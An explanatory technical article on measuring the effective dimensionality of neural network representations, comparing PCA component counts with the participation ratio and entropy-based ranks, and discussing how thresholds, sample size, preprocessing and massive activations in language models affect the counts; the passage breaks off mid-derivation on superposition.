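# Effective dimensionality of neural representations: counting principal components, and whether the count predicts how well linear heads generalise

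## What is the effective dimensionality of a representation, and how is it computed?

The effective dimensionality of a neural representation is an estimate of how many directions a network's internal activity varies along. It is usually much smaller than the number of directions in which the activity could vary. Researchers compute it in several ways, and on some data the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

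As a neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one per unit. The list that a chosen layer produces for one input is the *representation* of that input. Its length, d, is the width of the layer, typically a few hundred or a few thousand. A representation is a point in a d-dimensional space, and the representations of many inputs form a cloud of points, which usually stretches much further in some directions than in others. The most common measure of effective dimensionality is the number of principal components (perpendicular directions, sorted by how far the cloud spreads along them) needed to account for 90%, 95% or 99% of the cloud's variance.

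Effective dimensionality is popular partly because people interpret it as a count of features. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel or a sentence is in French. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If all these directions were perpendicular, counting directions would come close to counting features. But networks may represent more features than the space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

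The other interpretation concerns prediction. A *linear head* multiplies each of a representation's d activations by a weight and adds up the results. A linear regressor outputs that sum, while a linear classifier computes one sum per class and picks the class with the largest. Many networks end in a linear head. In deep Q-learning, for example, a network learns to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) write this estimate as a weighted sum of the outputs of the second-to-last layer, so the last layer is a linear head and the layers before it produce the representation.

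A *linear probe* is a linear head trained on a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes linear probing as the default way to evaluate a large family of networks that learn from images without labels. The researcher fits a linear classifier on labelled images and measures its accuracy on a test set. *Generalisation* is performance on inputs outside the training set. It can be much worse than performance on the training examples, because a head with thousands of weights and few examples can fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers are interested in dimension because a head with fewer directions to draw on can fit fewer of these patterns, though it may also have less information.

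### From activations to a component count

The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which creates new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). For a representation, the computation has five steps.

1. Choose a layer and n inputs, run the network on each input, and stack the n representations as the rows of an n × d matrix $H$.
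2. Compute the average row and subtract it from every row. Call the result $\tilde H$.
3. Form the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n-1}\tilde H^\top \tilde H$. It has d rows and d columns. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual units, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together.
4. Find the eigenvalues of $C$ and sort them, largest first: $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. This list is the *spectrum*.
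5. Add up eigenvalues from the top until the running total reaches the chosen share of the whole. The number of eigenvalues this takes is the component count.

For a 90% threshold, step 5 reads

$$k_{90} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} \ge 0.90\right\},$$

and k95 and k99 follow in the same way.

An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix scales without turning, so $Cv = \lambda v$. When $v$ has length one, the eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the variance of the data along $v$. The eigenvectors are the principal components. They are perpendicular to one another, and the variances along them add up to the total variance of the $d$ units. Without step 2, the distance of the whole cloud from the origin would count as spread. With $n$ inputs, at most $n - 1$ eigenvalues are nonzero, however wide the layer is.

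Many programs skip steps 3 and 4 and compute the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $\tilde H$ directly. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. Here $\sigma_i^2 = (n-1)\lambda_i$, and the factor $n-1$ cancels in the ratio, so the count is the same. Dividing by $n$ in step 3, as some papers do, doesn't change the count for the same reason. Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020) used the covariance method in *Principal Component Networks* because it ran much faster in their software.

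Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations per image, so the researcher must also decide what counts as a data point. Waleffe and Rekatsinas treat every position in the grid as a separate data point, with one coordinate per filter. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, do the same, and point out that earlier work averaged over the image instead. The two choices produce different sets of data points, so their dimension counts are not comparable.

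The threshold is a convention. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* gives 70% to 95% as the usual range for this kind of rule and describes choosing the level as the rule's obvious problem.

### One spectrum, worked by hand

Suppose a layer has six units and the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The total variance is 8. The largest component explains 4/8, or 50%, and adding the others in order brings the total to 75%, 87.5%, 93.75%, 97.5% and 100%. Reaching 90% therefore takes four components (k90 = 4), reaching 95% takes five (k95 = 5), and reaching 99% takes all six (k99 = 6).

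Several other measures need no threshold. Most follow the idea, stated by Del Giudice (2020), that effective dimensionality is the number of perpendicular dimensions *with equal variance* that would be equivalent to the data. This number need not be whole. The component count does not strictly fit this idea, because a layer with ten equal eigenvalues should score 10 but has a k90 of 9.

The *participation ratio* squares the sum of the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their squares:

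$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

In the example, the eigenvalues sum to 8, and the square of that is 64. Their squares are 16, 4, 1, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 21.38, so the ratio is 64/21.38, or about 3.0. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows why the formula behaves like a softened rank (here, rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues). If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly n. If one of the n then shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n, whereas the rank stays at n until that eigenvalue reaches zero. The measure is common in work on both biological and artificial networks. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it to both hidden activations and weight matrices, so readers have to check which one a reported value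 describes.

The *entropy rank* starts by turning the eigenvalues into shares of the total, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and treats the shares as if they were probabilities:

$$\text{entropy rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The sum in the exponent is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all shares are equal. In the example the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0375 and 0.025, so the entropy is 1.34 and the entropy rank is about 3.8. Like the participation ratio, the entropy rank equals k for k equal variances. Roy and Vetterli proposed the measure in *The Effective Rank* for signal processing, where engineers wanted to minimise the rank of a matrix but found this awkward because rank is an integer. Janik and Witaszczyk applied it to layers of image classifiers, arguing that the usual threshold adds an arbitrary parameter.

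RankMe, the measure that Garrido and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula with *singular values* in place of variances: $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, which makes the shares more even. In the example, the largest variance is 20 times the smallest, but the largest singular value is only about 4.5 times the smallest, and the entropy rank rises from 3.8 to 5.2. The name "effective rank" is used for both versions. *PEIRA* (2026), a paper on learning from images without labels, uses it for the singular-value version, which it calls the standard diagnostic in that field. *NeuroLens* (2026), a paper on brain recordings, uses it for the variance version. Unlike PCA, RankMe also doesn't subtract the mean from the embedding matrix before taking its singular values.

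*Stable rank* is a cruder measure. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, a 2015 monograph on random matrices, defines it for a matrix $B$ as the sum of all squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a centred data matrix, this equals the total variance divided by the variance along the top principal component, which is 8/4 = 2 in the example. Stable rank never exceeds the rank, and numerical analysts like it because small changes in the matrix change it only slightly. The choice of matrix matters a good deal, since applying the formula to the covariance matrix of the same data gives 21.38/16, or about 1.3.

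That monograph abbreviates stable rank as "srank". In reinforcement learning, *srank* means something else, the threshold count of Kumar and colleagues:

$$\text{srank}_\delta = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \ge 1 - \delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01.$$

srank has the form of k99, but with singular values in place of variances. The six singular values in the example are proportional to 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 6.12. The first five make up 92.7% of the sum, short of 99%, so srank = 6, which equals k99 here. At a 90% threshold, the variance rule needs four components and the singular value rule needs five. In general, srank is the stricter rule because taking square roots increases the weak components' share of the total.

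### Where the measures come apart

Measures of effective dimensionality can differ much more for a wide layer whose eigenvalues fall off slowly than for one with only six eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has d = 1000 and its i-th eigenvalue is 1/i, so the eigenvalues run 1, 0.5, 0.333 and so on down to 0.001.

| Measure | Spectrum (4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Spectrum 1/i, d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 7.5 |
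| Participation ratio | 3.0 | 34 |
| Entropy rank, from variances | 3.8 | 180 |
| k90 | 4 | 473 |
| Entropy rank, from singular values | 5.2 | 787 |
| srank (δ = 0.01) | 6 | 981 |
| Rank | 6 | 1000 |

The sum of 1/i up to k is close to ln k + 0.577, so the total over 1000 components is 7.49. The sum reaches 90% of that total, 6.74, at k = 473. The participation ratio is 7.49² divided by the sum of 1/i², which is 1.64, giving about 34. The gap comes from how the two measures treat the weaker components. Components 501 to 1000 carry about 9% of the variance, nearly all of the 10% that k90 leaves out, but only about 0.06% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. The top few components make up almost all of that sum, which is the denominator of the participation ratio.

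The gap between the two measures widens as layers get wider. For this family of spectra, k90 is roughly 0.94 × d^0.9, so it grows nearly in proportion to layer width, while the participation ratio grows only with the square of the logarithm of d. Going from 1000 units to 10,000 raises k90 from 473 to about 3,760 and the participation ratio from 34 to about 58. A researcher comparing a narrow network with a wide one could therefore report, from the same activations, either that dimensionality rose eightfold or that it less than doubled. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) treats this problem more generally, for several effective ranks including the stable rank. Depending on the shape of the singular-value distribution, these ranks can grow in proportion to the size of the matrix, grow more slowly, or stay constant.

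Such disagreements sometimes matter little on real data. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, a study of recordings from animal brains, found that the participation ratio correlates well with the number of components that explain 70% of the variance, although 70% is a low threshold and leaves out most of the tail. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied the outputs of language models are, observes that the participation ratio and the entropy rank often agree qualitatively, because both rise as the spectrum becomes more even. It adds that heavy tails can make their values differ, since the entropy is more sensitive to the tail. So changing the measure may change the values but preserve the ranking of networks, at least when the spectra have similar shapes.

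On any spectrum, the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the entropy rank over variances, which is at most the rank. The component count has no fixed place in that order. For a hundred equal eigenvalues, those four measures all equal 100 and k90 is 90, whereas on the power law k90 is far above three of them. Reporting more than one measure is therefore sensible. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses a threshold count as its main measure but also reports the entropy rank and stable rank because any threshold is arbitrary.

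All of these measures can fall either because the weak directions shrank or because one strong direction grew, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose the top eigenvalue in the worked example doubles from 4 to 8 and nothing else changes. The cloud loses no spread in any direction, but the total variance rises to 12, three components now explain 92% of it, and k90 drops from 4 to 3. The participation ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.1 and the stable rank from 2 to 1.5.

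### Other quantities with similar names

*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie, even if that surface bends. For points scattered evenly along a circle in a plane, the intrinsic dimension is 1, because the angle alone locates any of them. PCA can use only straight directions, and the circle spreads equally along two of them, so k90 and the participation ratio are both 2. In a space with more dimensions, a single curve can wind through dozens of perpendicular directions, so the gap between the two kinds of measure is limited only by d. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension in trained image classifiers is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in a layer. They also report that linear estimates such as PCA fail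 to reveal its relation to test accuracy. A result about either intrinsic dimension or the component count is therefore not evidence about the other.

Matrix theorists also use "intrinsic dimension" for a quantity unrelated to curved surfaces. For a covariance matrix, it is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, which is 2 in the worked example. It equals the stable rank of the centred data matrix. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) proves that adding one positive semidefinite matrix to another can lower this quantity. The doubled eigenvalue above is an example.

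"Effective dimension" can also refer to a model's *parameters*, the weights that training adjusts. It is then computed from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, or of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. It estimates how many combinations of weights the data determine. The parameter space has one axis per weight, often millions of them, whereas a representation has one axis per unit. A network could have a high effective dimension in its parameters and a low one in its representation.

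### The measure in use

In an early example, Waleffe and Rekatsinas counted the principal components whose variance exceeds a cut-off of 0.1, regardless of the total variance. This variant of the count has since become less common. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of varying width on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped when accuracy on held-out images levelled off. A layer of 450 units reached 98% test accuracy, and its activations had just over 40 components above the cut-off.

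In another experiment, Waleffe and Rekatsinas followed an 8,192-dimensional layer of a small convolutional network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. For the first two passes through the data, the count stayed near 50 while test accuracy climbed to 70%. By the fifth pass, the count had reached about 200 and test accuracy had peaked at 75%. As training continued, the network overfitted and more directions crossed the cut-off. They conjecture that the directions that appeared after the second pass are mainly noise.

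They used the observation to shrink networks. They trained a wide network briefly, ran PCA on each layer's activations, projected the weights onto the high-variance directions, and continued training the smaller network. On the CIFAR-10 network this cut the number of weights from 2.4 million to about 102,000, and accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, a wide residual network went from 98 million weights to 62 million with almost no change in accuracy, and the older VGG-19 design went from 144 million to 27 million and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. These results are good evidence that the networks did not need their low-variance directions to train well. They are weaker evidence about what the discarded directions held, because the smaller networks kept training after the cut and could recover some of what was removed.

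A count based on an absolute cut-off depends on the scale of the activations, while one based on shares of variance does not. All six variances in the worked spectrum exceed 0.1, but halving every activation divides each variance by four and leaves only four above the cut-off. The network would still compute exactly the same function if the weights of the next layer were doubled. Some of the rise from 50 to 200 could therefore reflect activations growing during training, whereas uniform growth would not change k90.

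Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, show what current practice looks like. Their main subject is TabPFN-3, a network of 53 million parameters that makes predictions about tables. The user supplies some rows with known labels and some rows without, and the network predicts the missing labels in one go, with no change to its weights. Such networks go by the name of tabular foundation models. The part that Gong and colleagues study is a stack of 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, in which every row of the table has a representation of 512 numbers. On each of 272 classification datasets they collected the representations of the unlabelled rows at every layer, subtracted the mean, and computed the smallest number of components that explain 90% of the variance. This is k90 exactly as in the five steps above. (They cite Ansuini and colleagues for it, but say that theirs is a measure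 of the variance spectrum and does not estimate a curved surface.)

The count rises sharply over the early layers, stays high through the middle of the network, and drops near the output. The counts are small compared with 512. One analysis included only the rows on which the network's prediction had stopped changing by layer 9, in the 60 datasets where such rows were most common. The mean count was 22.8 at layer 9, 28.0 at layer 20 and 13.3 at layer 23, so the representations of these rows kept changing shape long after the predictions had stopped changing.

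Gong and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe on each layer for 72 of the datasets. During the early rise, the count grew by about 11 components on average and probe accuracy grew by 2.7 percentage points. During the late drop, the count fell by 10.6 components and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The count ended close to where it began, but the probes ended 3.3 points better. Across the layers of this network, k90 is therefore a poor guide to how well a linear head will do. The late drop is associated with separation between classes. Across 105 datasets with three or more classes, those whose count fell most over the last layers tended to show the largest growth in the gap between a row's best-matching and second-best-matching class (a rank correlation of 0.51). Gong and colleagues don't claim a causal direction for this association.

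When random weights replaced the trained ones, the rise and fall became a flat line on all four datasets tested, so the pattern comes from learning and not from the architecture alone. Four other tabular models showed the same broad shape in very different proportions. At the output, the count was still 2.6 times its first-layer value in TabPFN-v2, but only 0.6 times in TabICL. A more conventional transformer, trained from labels on each dataset, showed the late drop with hardly any rise before it. The evidence from a miniature version of the model, built with three, four or five layers, is weaker than it looks, because its counts were all 1 or 2 and a "doubling" there is a single component crossing a threshold.

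The rise and fall persisted at variance thresholds of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and the peak was always between 2.4 and 2.5 times the starting value. The final drop shrank steadily as the threshold rose, from a factor of 2.8 at 80% to 1.8 at 95%, which suggests that the weakest components contract less than middling ones. Rescaling the data before PCA also preserved the rise and fall on the six datasets tested.

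The result for one of those rescalings, whitening, is puzzling. Whitening gives all principal components the same variance, so if Gong and colleagues had whitened each layer separately, k90 would have been 90% of the number of available components at every depth, and the curve would have been close to flat. But their ratios after whitening match the raw ones to the second decimal, 4.00 for the rise and 2.41 for the fall. Either they whitened in some other way, perhaps with one transformation for all layers, or the step had no effect.

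## How much does the count depend on the threshold, the sample and the preprocessing?

Gong and colleagues found the same rise and fall in TabPFN-3 at every threshold they tried, but the counts themselves depend on the threshold, the number of inputs, the scaling of the units and the choice of inputs. In one language model, including or excluding the first token of each text probably accounts for the difference between a k90 of 1 and a k90 of about 2,000.

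### The threshold

Papers use different variance thresholds because spectra usually fall off gradually, with no abrupt drop to mark a natural cutoff. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of a brain–computer interface, uses 80% and checks the result against the participation ratio. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses 98%, and *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses 99%.

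Raising the threshold never lowers the count. How much the count rises depends on the tail of the spectrum, as three invented layers of 1,000 units illustrate.

| Spectrum | k50 | k70 | k90 | k99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each eigenvalue is half the one before | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Ten equal eigenvalues share 95% of the variance, 990 equal ones share 5% | 6 | 8 | 10 | 802 |
| The i-th eigenvalue is 1/i | 24 | 106 | 473 | 928 |

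In the layer with ten strong eigenvalues, k90 counts exactly those ten. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% adds 792 components, because each weak one explains only 0.005% of the variance.

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between layers of a real network. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how language models represent words, gives counts at 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance for the first, middle and last layers of 16 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layer needs fewer components than the first at 50% (240 against 373) but more at 90% (2,051 against 1,722), because it has both stronger leading directions and a longer tail. In OLMo-2-7B, the middle layer needs fewer components than the first at 50% (310 against 404) but already needs more at 70% (896 against 833). A claim that one layer has fewer dimensions than another is therefore safe only if it holds at several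 thresholds.

### The number of inputs

However wide the layer is, 200 inputs cannot give a count above 199. The bias sets in long before the count reaches that ceiling.

Suppose the d units of a layer vary independently, each with variance 1. The true covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the participation ratio is d. In a sample of n inputs, the entries off the diagonal come out as small random numbers with a variance of about 1/n. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so these roughly d² chance correlations raise that sum from d to about d + d²/n. The sum of the eigenvalues stays close to d. The estimate is therefore

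$$PR_{\text{est}} \approx \frac{d^2}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{dn}{d+n}.$$

If a layer's 1,000 units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its participation ratio is 1,000, but the estimate is about 500 from 1,000 inputs and 909 from 10,000. Small samples also lower the component count. This layer needs 900 components to reach 90% of the variance (k90), but the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spectra of such random samples, puts the k90 measured on 1,000 inputs at about 510.

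*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a more general rule, with one term for the inputs that the researcher did not sample and one for the units. In an artificial network the researcher can record every unit, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{est}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}.$$

The rule assumes that both quantities are large and that the activation vectors have similar lengths. It implies that the number of inputs needed depends on the layer's true dimensionality, not its width. An estimate within 10% of the true ratio needs about nine times as many inputs as that ratio. Using the same number of inputs for every layer also shrinks the differences between layers. Two layers with true ratios of 100 and 1,000, measured on 500 inputs, have estimated ratios of 83 and 333.

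The same paper offers a correction. The participation ratio is a ratio of two averages over products of activations, and the bias comes from products that repeat an input or a unit where they should use two independent ones. The corrected estimator averages only over products whose inputs and units are all different. A small bias remains, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased. On artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate recovered that value over a wide range of sample sizes.

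A test on Llama 3 used 483 sentences in each of nine languages, with the representation of each sentence's last token (a word or piece of a word). On a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. The corrected estimate had the same profile and showed finer differences between layers. A small sample may therefore be enough to rank the layers of one network but useless for estimating how many dimensions any of them has.

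*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reports that component counts based on explained variance depend on the number of recorded neurons as strongly as the participation ratio does. The researchers had a formula for the participation ratio that let them extrapolate it to remove this dependence, but they had no such formula for the counts. A practical way to check a k90 is to recompute it on half the inputs and see whether it changes.

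Averaging over many small samples does not remove the bias caused by their size. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes an entropy rank for each batch of text and reports the mean over batches. The mean varies less than the value from a single batch, but the single-batch values are all biased in the same direction, so the mean is biased too and depends on the batch size.

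Effective dimensionality also varies somewhat between training runs. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained one GPT-2-sized architecture eight times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The participation ratio of the early layers ranged from 98 to 107 in the five runs that converged, and from 30 to 46 in the three that ended with clearly worse predictions. A difference of a few per cent between two networks trained once each could easily be due to chance.

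### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison against chance. The researcher shuffles each unit's values across the inputs, separately for every unit, so each unit keeps its variance but any remaining correlation between units is accidental. Repeating the shuffle and PCA many times gives a range for each eigenvalue. The count is the number of real eigenvalues that exceed those from the shuffled data. Because the shuffled data have the same n and d as the real data, the comparison allows for sample size.

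Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, tested dimensionality estimates on artificial brain recordings made by mixing six independent signals into 96 channels. For parallel analysis, they shuffled the data 200 times and kept the eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. When the mixing was linear and free of noise, parallel analysis, k90 and the participation ratio all gave about six, though they had chosen the 90% threshold because it worked in this case. When they also passed the channels through a steep exponential function, all three overestimated, in the worst case by more than 400%. Parallel analysis did best of the three, and they judged a variance cut-off the least accurate method they tried. Noise raised every estimate.

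These results do not carry over directly to large networks. Parallel analysis was accurate on linear data only up to a true dimensionality of about 20, and a layer of a language model often has a k90 in the hundreds. The method can also reject directions that are real. If the units have equal variances and there are many inputs, the shuffled eigenvalues all approach the average variance, so only components with above-average variance pass. For the spectrum 1/i with 1,000 units, 133 components pass and the other 867 fail, however reliably they could be measured.

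### Centring, scaling and averaging

Skipping the centring step usually lowers the count, because the mean then acts as one very strong component. For example, if 1,000 independent units each apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to normally distributed input with mean zero, their centred participation ratio is 1,000. Because all the outputs are zero or positive, the direction of the mean takes up 32% of the total without centring, and the participation ratio drops to about 10. k90 only falls from 900 to about 850, but it would also fall to 1 if the mean were far enough from the origin.

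Centring usually means subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs. It can also mean subtracting each input's mean over the units, which gives a different number that *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* calls the neuron dimensionality.

Rescaling the units also changes the count. When Altan and colleagues multiplied each channel by a random factor between 1 and 10, most of their estimates fell because the channels with large factors dominated the variance. Dividing every unit by its standard deviation, which is equivalent to running PCA on the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix, usually raises the count. It also gives a unit that hardly varies the same weight as the most active one, so part of the increase may be amplified noise. A linear head can undo any such rescaling through its weights, so the count can change while the information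 available to the head stays the same.

The count also depends on whether it is taken before or after a nonlinear function. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) studied the softmax, which turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. They measured rank in a 100-class image classifier by counting the singular values above a small cut-off. During training, the rank of the scores stayed low while the rank of the probabilities quickly reached its maximum. They then multiplied random score matrices of rank 1 to 5 by increasingly large constants. This left the rank of the scores unchanged but raised the rank after the softmax.

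A ReLU can raise or lower the count. If 100 units each compute the same quantity x minus a different constant, their centred activations have rank 1 before the ReLU. After it, each unit is zero until x exceeds that unit's constant, so the rank can reach 100, although a few components still carry most of the variance. A ReLU can also remove variance, because it outputs zero for any unit that is negative on every input.

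When the eigenvalues have a long tail, applying the threshold to singular values instead of variances can greatly raise the count. In the invented layer with ten strong eigenvalues and 990 weak ones, the 90% rule gives 10 for variances and 858 for singular values.

Averaging before PCA usually lowers the count. If each row is the mean over m independent positions in a text or image, the variance between texts survives, but the variance within each text shrinks by a factor of m. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studies a language model that plays many rounds of a game, and averages its activations over games before PCA so that differences between games don't mix with differences between rounds. This left 64 rows per analysis, so no count could exceed 63. Four components explained between 61% and 64% of the variance in the averages, and the individual games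 would almost certainly need more components to explain the same share.

### Outliers in language models

Middle layers of several language models have a k90 of 1. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found this in GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where one component was enough at all three thresholds. The cause is a handful of extremely large values, called massive activations, which occur in a few units at a few token positions. They reach about 8,000 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B are between 30 and 40. Early layers write them, and they help to make certain tokens attract the network's attention whatever the text is about. (Timkey and van Schijndel had already reported in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the usual similarity measure between word representations.)

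A few outliers can dominate the total variance because variance grows with the square of distance. If one token in 128 lies 60 times as far from the mean as the others typically do, it alone puts about 96% of the variance on one axis.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first principal component's share of the variance in ten language models. In the middle layers, it was between 70% and 99.9%. In the small model Pythia-160M, it was 5% at the input, 59% after the third block, and between 91% and 93% over the next five blocks, then fell to 6% after the final normalisation. With random weights, it stayed between about 4% and 5% at every depth, so the high share results from training.

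They also recomputed PCA after dropping the first token of every text.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token fixes the outlier problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing for Pythia and Qwen, whose outliers also occur at other positions. In Gemma, the share fell to 14.9% when Delisle and Tan removed all special markers. Llama's tokeniser normally adds a marker at the start of each text, and when that setting was off, dropping the first token left the share at 91%.

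This probably explains why two studies disagree about Llama-3.1-8B. Delisle and Tan's figures give its middle layer a k90 of 1, whereas *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports 2,051. That study collected representations of words, which would leave out the opening marker. GPT-2's software adds no marker, so its outlier falls on the first real word and stays in the data.

The effect of other remedies also depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8% of activation vectors that were more than five times as long as the median reduced the first component's share of the variance at one layer from 99.7% to 2.9%. Longer texts dilute the outliers. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share was 88% with 128 tokens of context, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. Image models have the same problem. In DINOv2, the first component held 96% of the variance over image patches, compared with 4% in a version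 trained with registers, which are extra tokens that the network can use for storage.

The dominant component carries little information about the text, but the network depends on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing its value with the overall average raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61, while replacing it with the average for that position left the loss at 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44. When Delisle and Tan tried to predict how common each token is in eight models, the first component alone explained at most 1.4% of the variation, and the full representation explained more than 91%. A k90 of 1 in these layers reflects very large variance along one axis, and the rest of the representation is as rich as elsewhere.

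### The choice of inputs

A spectrum describes a network on a particular set of inputs. Lee and colleagues generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with twelve open slots and 50 possible words for each, and collected the last token's representation for 10,000 sentences at a time. In some datasets they chose the words for neighbouring slots together, in groups of two, three or four, which left fewer independent choices per sentence. k99 fell as the groups got larger.

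They then shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroyed the meaning. This raised k99, while the intrinsic dimension fell sharply. In seven of the nine models, k99 increased with the dataset's size when compressed with gzip, a standard file compressor, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 1.0. Each correlation covers only eight datasets, and it was negative in one of the other two models. The linear count seems to track how varied the inputs are on the surface, whether or not they make sense. A difference in a network's count between two corpora may therefore come entirely from the corpora.

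The count also grew in proportion to layer width across the Pythia models, while the intrinsic dimension stayed around 10. The fixed sample of 10,000 sentences would, if anything, understate that growth, because finite-sample bias lowers the count more in wide layers. Differences in raw counts between networks of different widths therefore largely reflect the widths, so the ratio of count to width, k/d, is a useful second number.

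### What a reproducible report must state

To reproduce a count, a reader needs:

- the network, the layer, and whether the activations come from before or after the nonlinear function and any normalisation;
- the source, number and length of the inputs, and the treatment of opening markers and other special tokens;
- what one row of the data matrix stands for (a token, the last token, an average, a position in an image), and how many rows there are compared with d;
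- any centring, rescaling or removal of outliers;
- the measure, the threshold, and whether it applies to variances or singular values;
- the count on half the rows, the count without the first component, and the spread over several training runs if the claim compares networks.

The best option is to publish the spectrum. It has at most a few thousand numbers per layer, and readers can use it to compute every measure at every threshold.

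## Does the count tell how many features a network uses?

A layer with a k90 of 50 invites the conclusion that the network uses about 50 features there. Whether that follows depends on how the layer stores its features. Most researchers start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a representation h is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$h \approx \mu + f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_M w_M.$$

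Here M is the number of features, $f_i$ is the value of feature i on the current input (say, 1 if the text is in French and 0 if not), $w_i$ is that feature's direction, and $\mu$ is a constant. Put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the feature values. The covariance matrix of the representation is then

$$C = W \Sigma W^\top.$$

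If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the feature values are uncorrelated, then each $w_i$ is an eigenvector of C, its eigenvalue is the variance of $f_i$, and there is exactly one component per feature. If the variances are also equal, 50 features give a rank of 50 and a k90 of 45. To draw a conclusion about the features that the network *uses*, we must also assume that a feature's variance reflects how much the network relies on it.

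Unequal variances alone can make the count much smaller than the number of features. The previous section's invented layer, with ten strong eigenvalues and 990 weak ones, has a k90 of 10, but it would have 1,000 features if each eigenvalue belonged to one feature. Rare features are especially easy to miss because they have little variance. A feature that equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has about 1/2,500 of the variance of one that equals 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest.

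### More features than dimensions

A layer of width d has at most d perpendicular directions, so it can store more than d features only in superposition. The component count can then be almost independent of the number of features.

Suppose that the M features are independent, that each has variance $s^2$, and that their directions are random vectors of length one. The covariance matrix is then

$$C = s^2 \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i w_i^\top.$$

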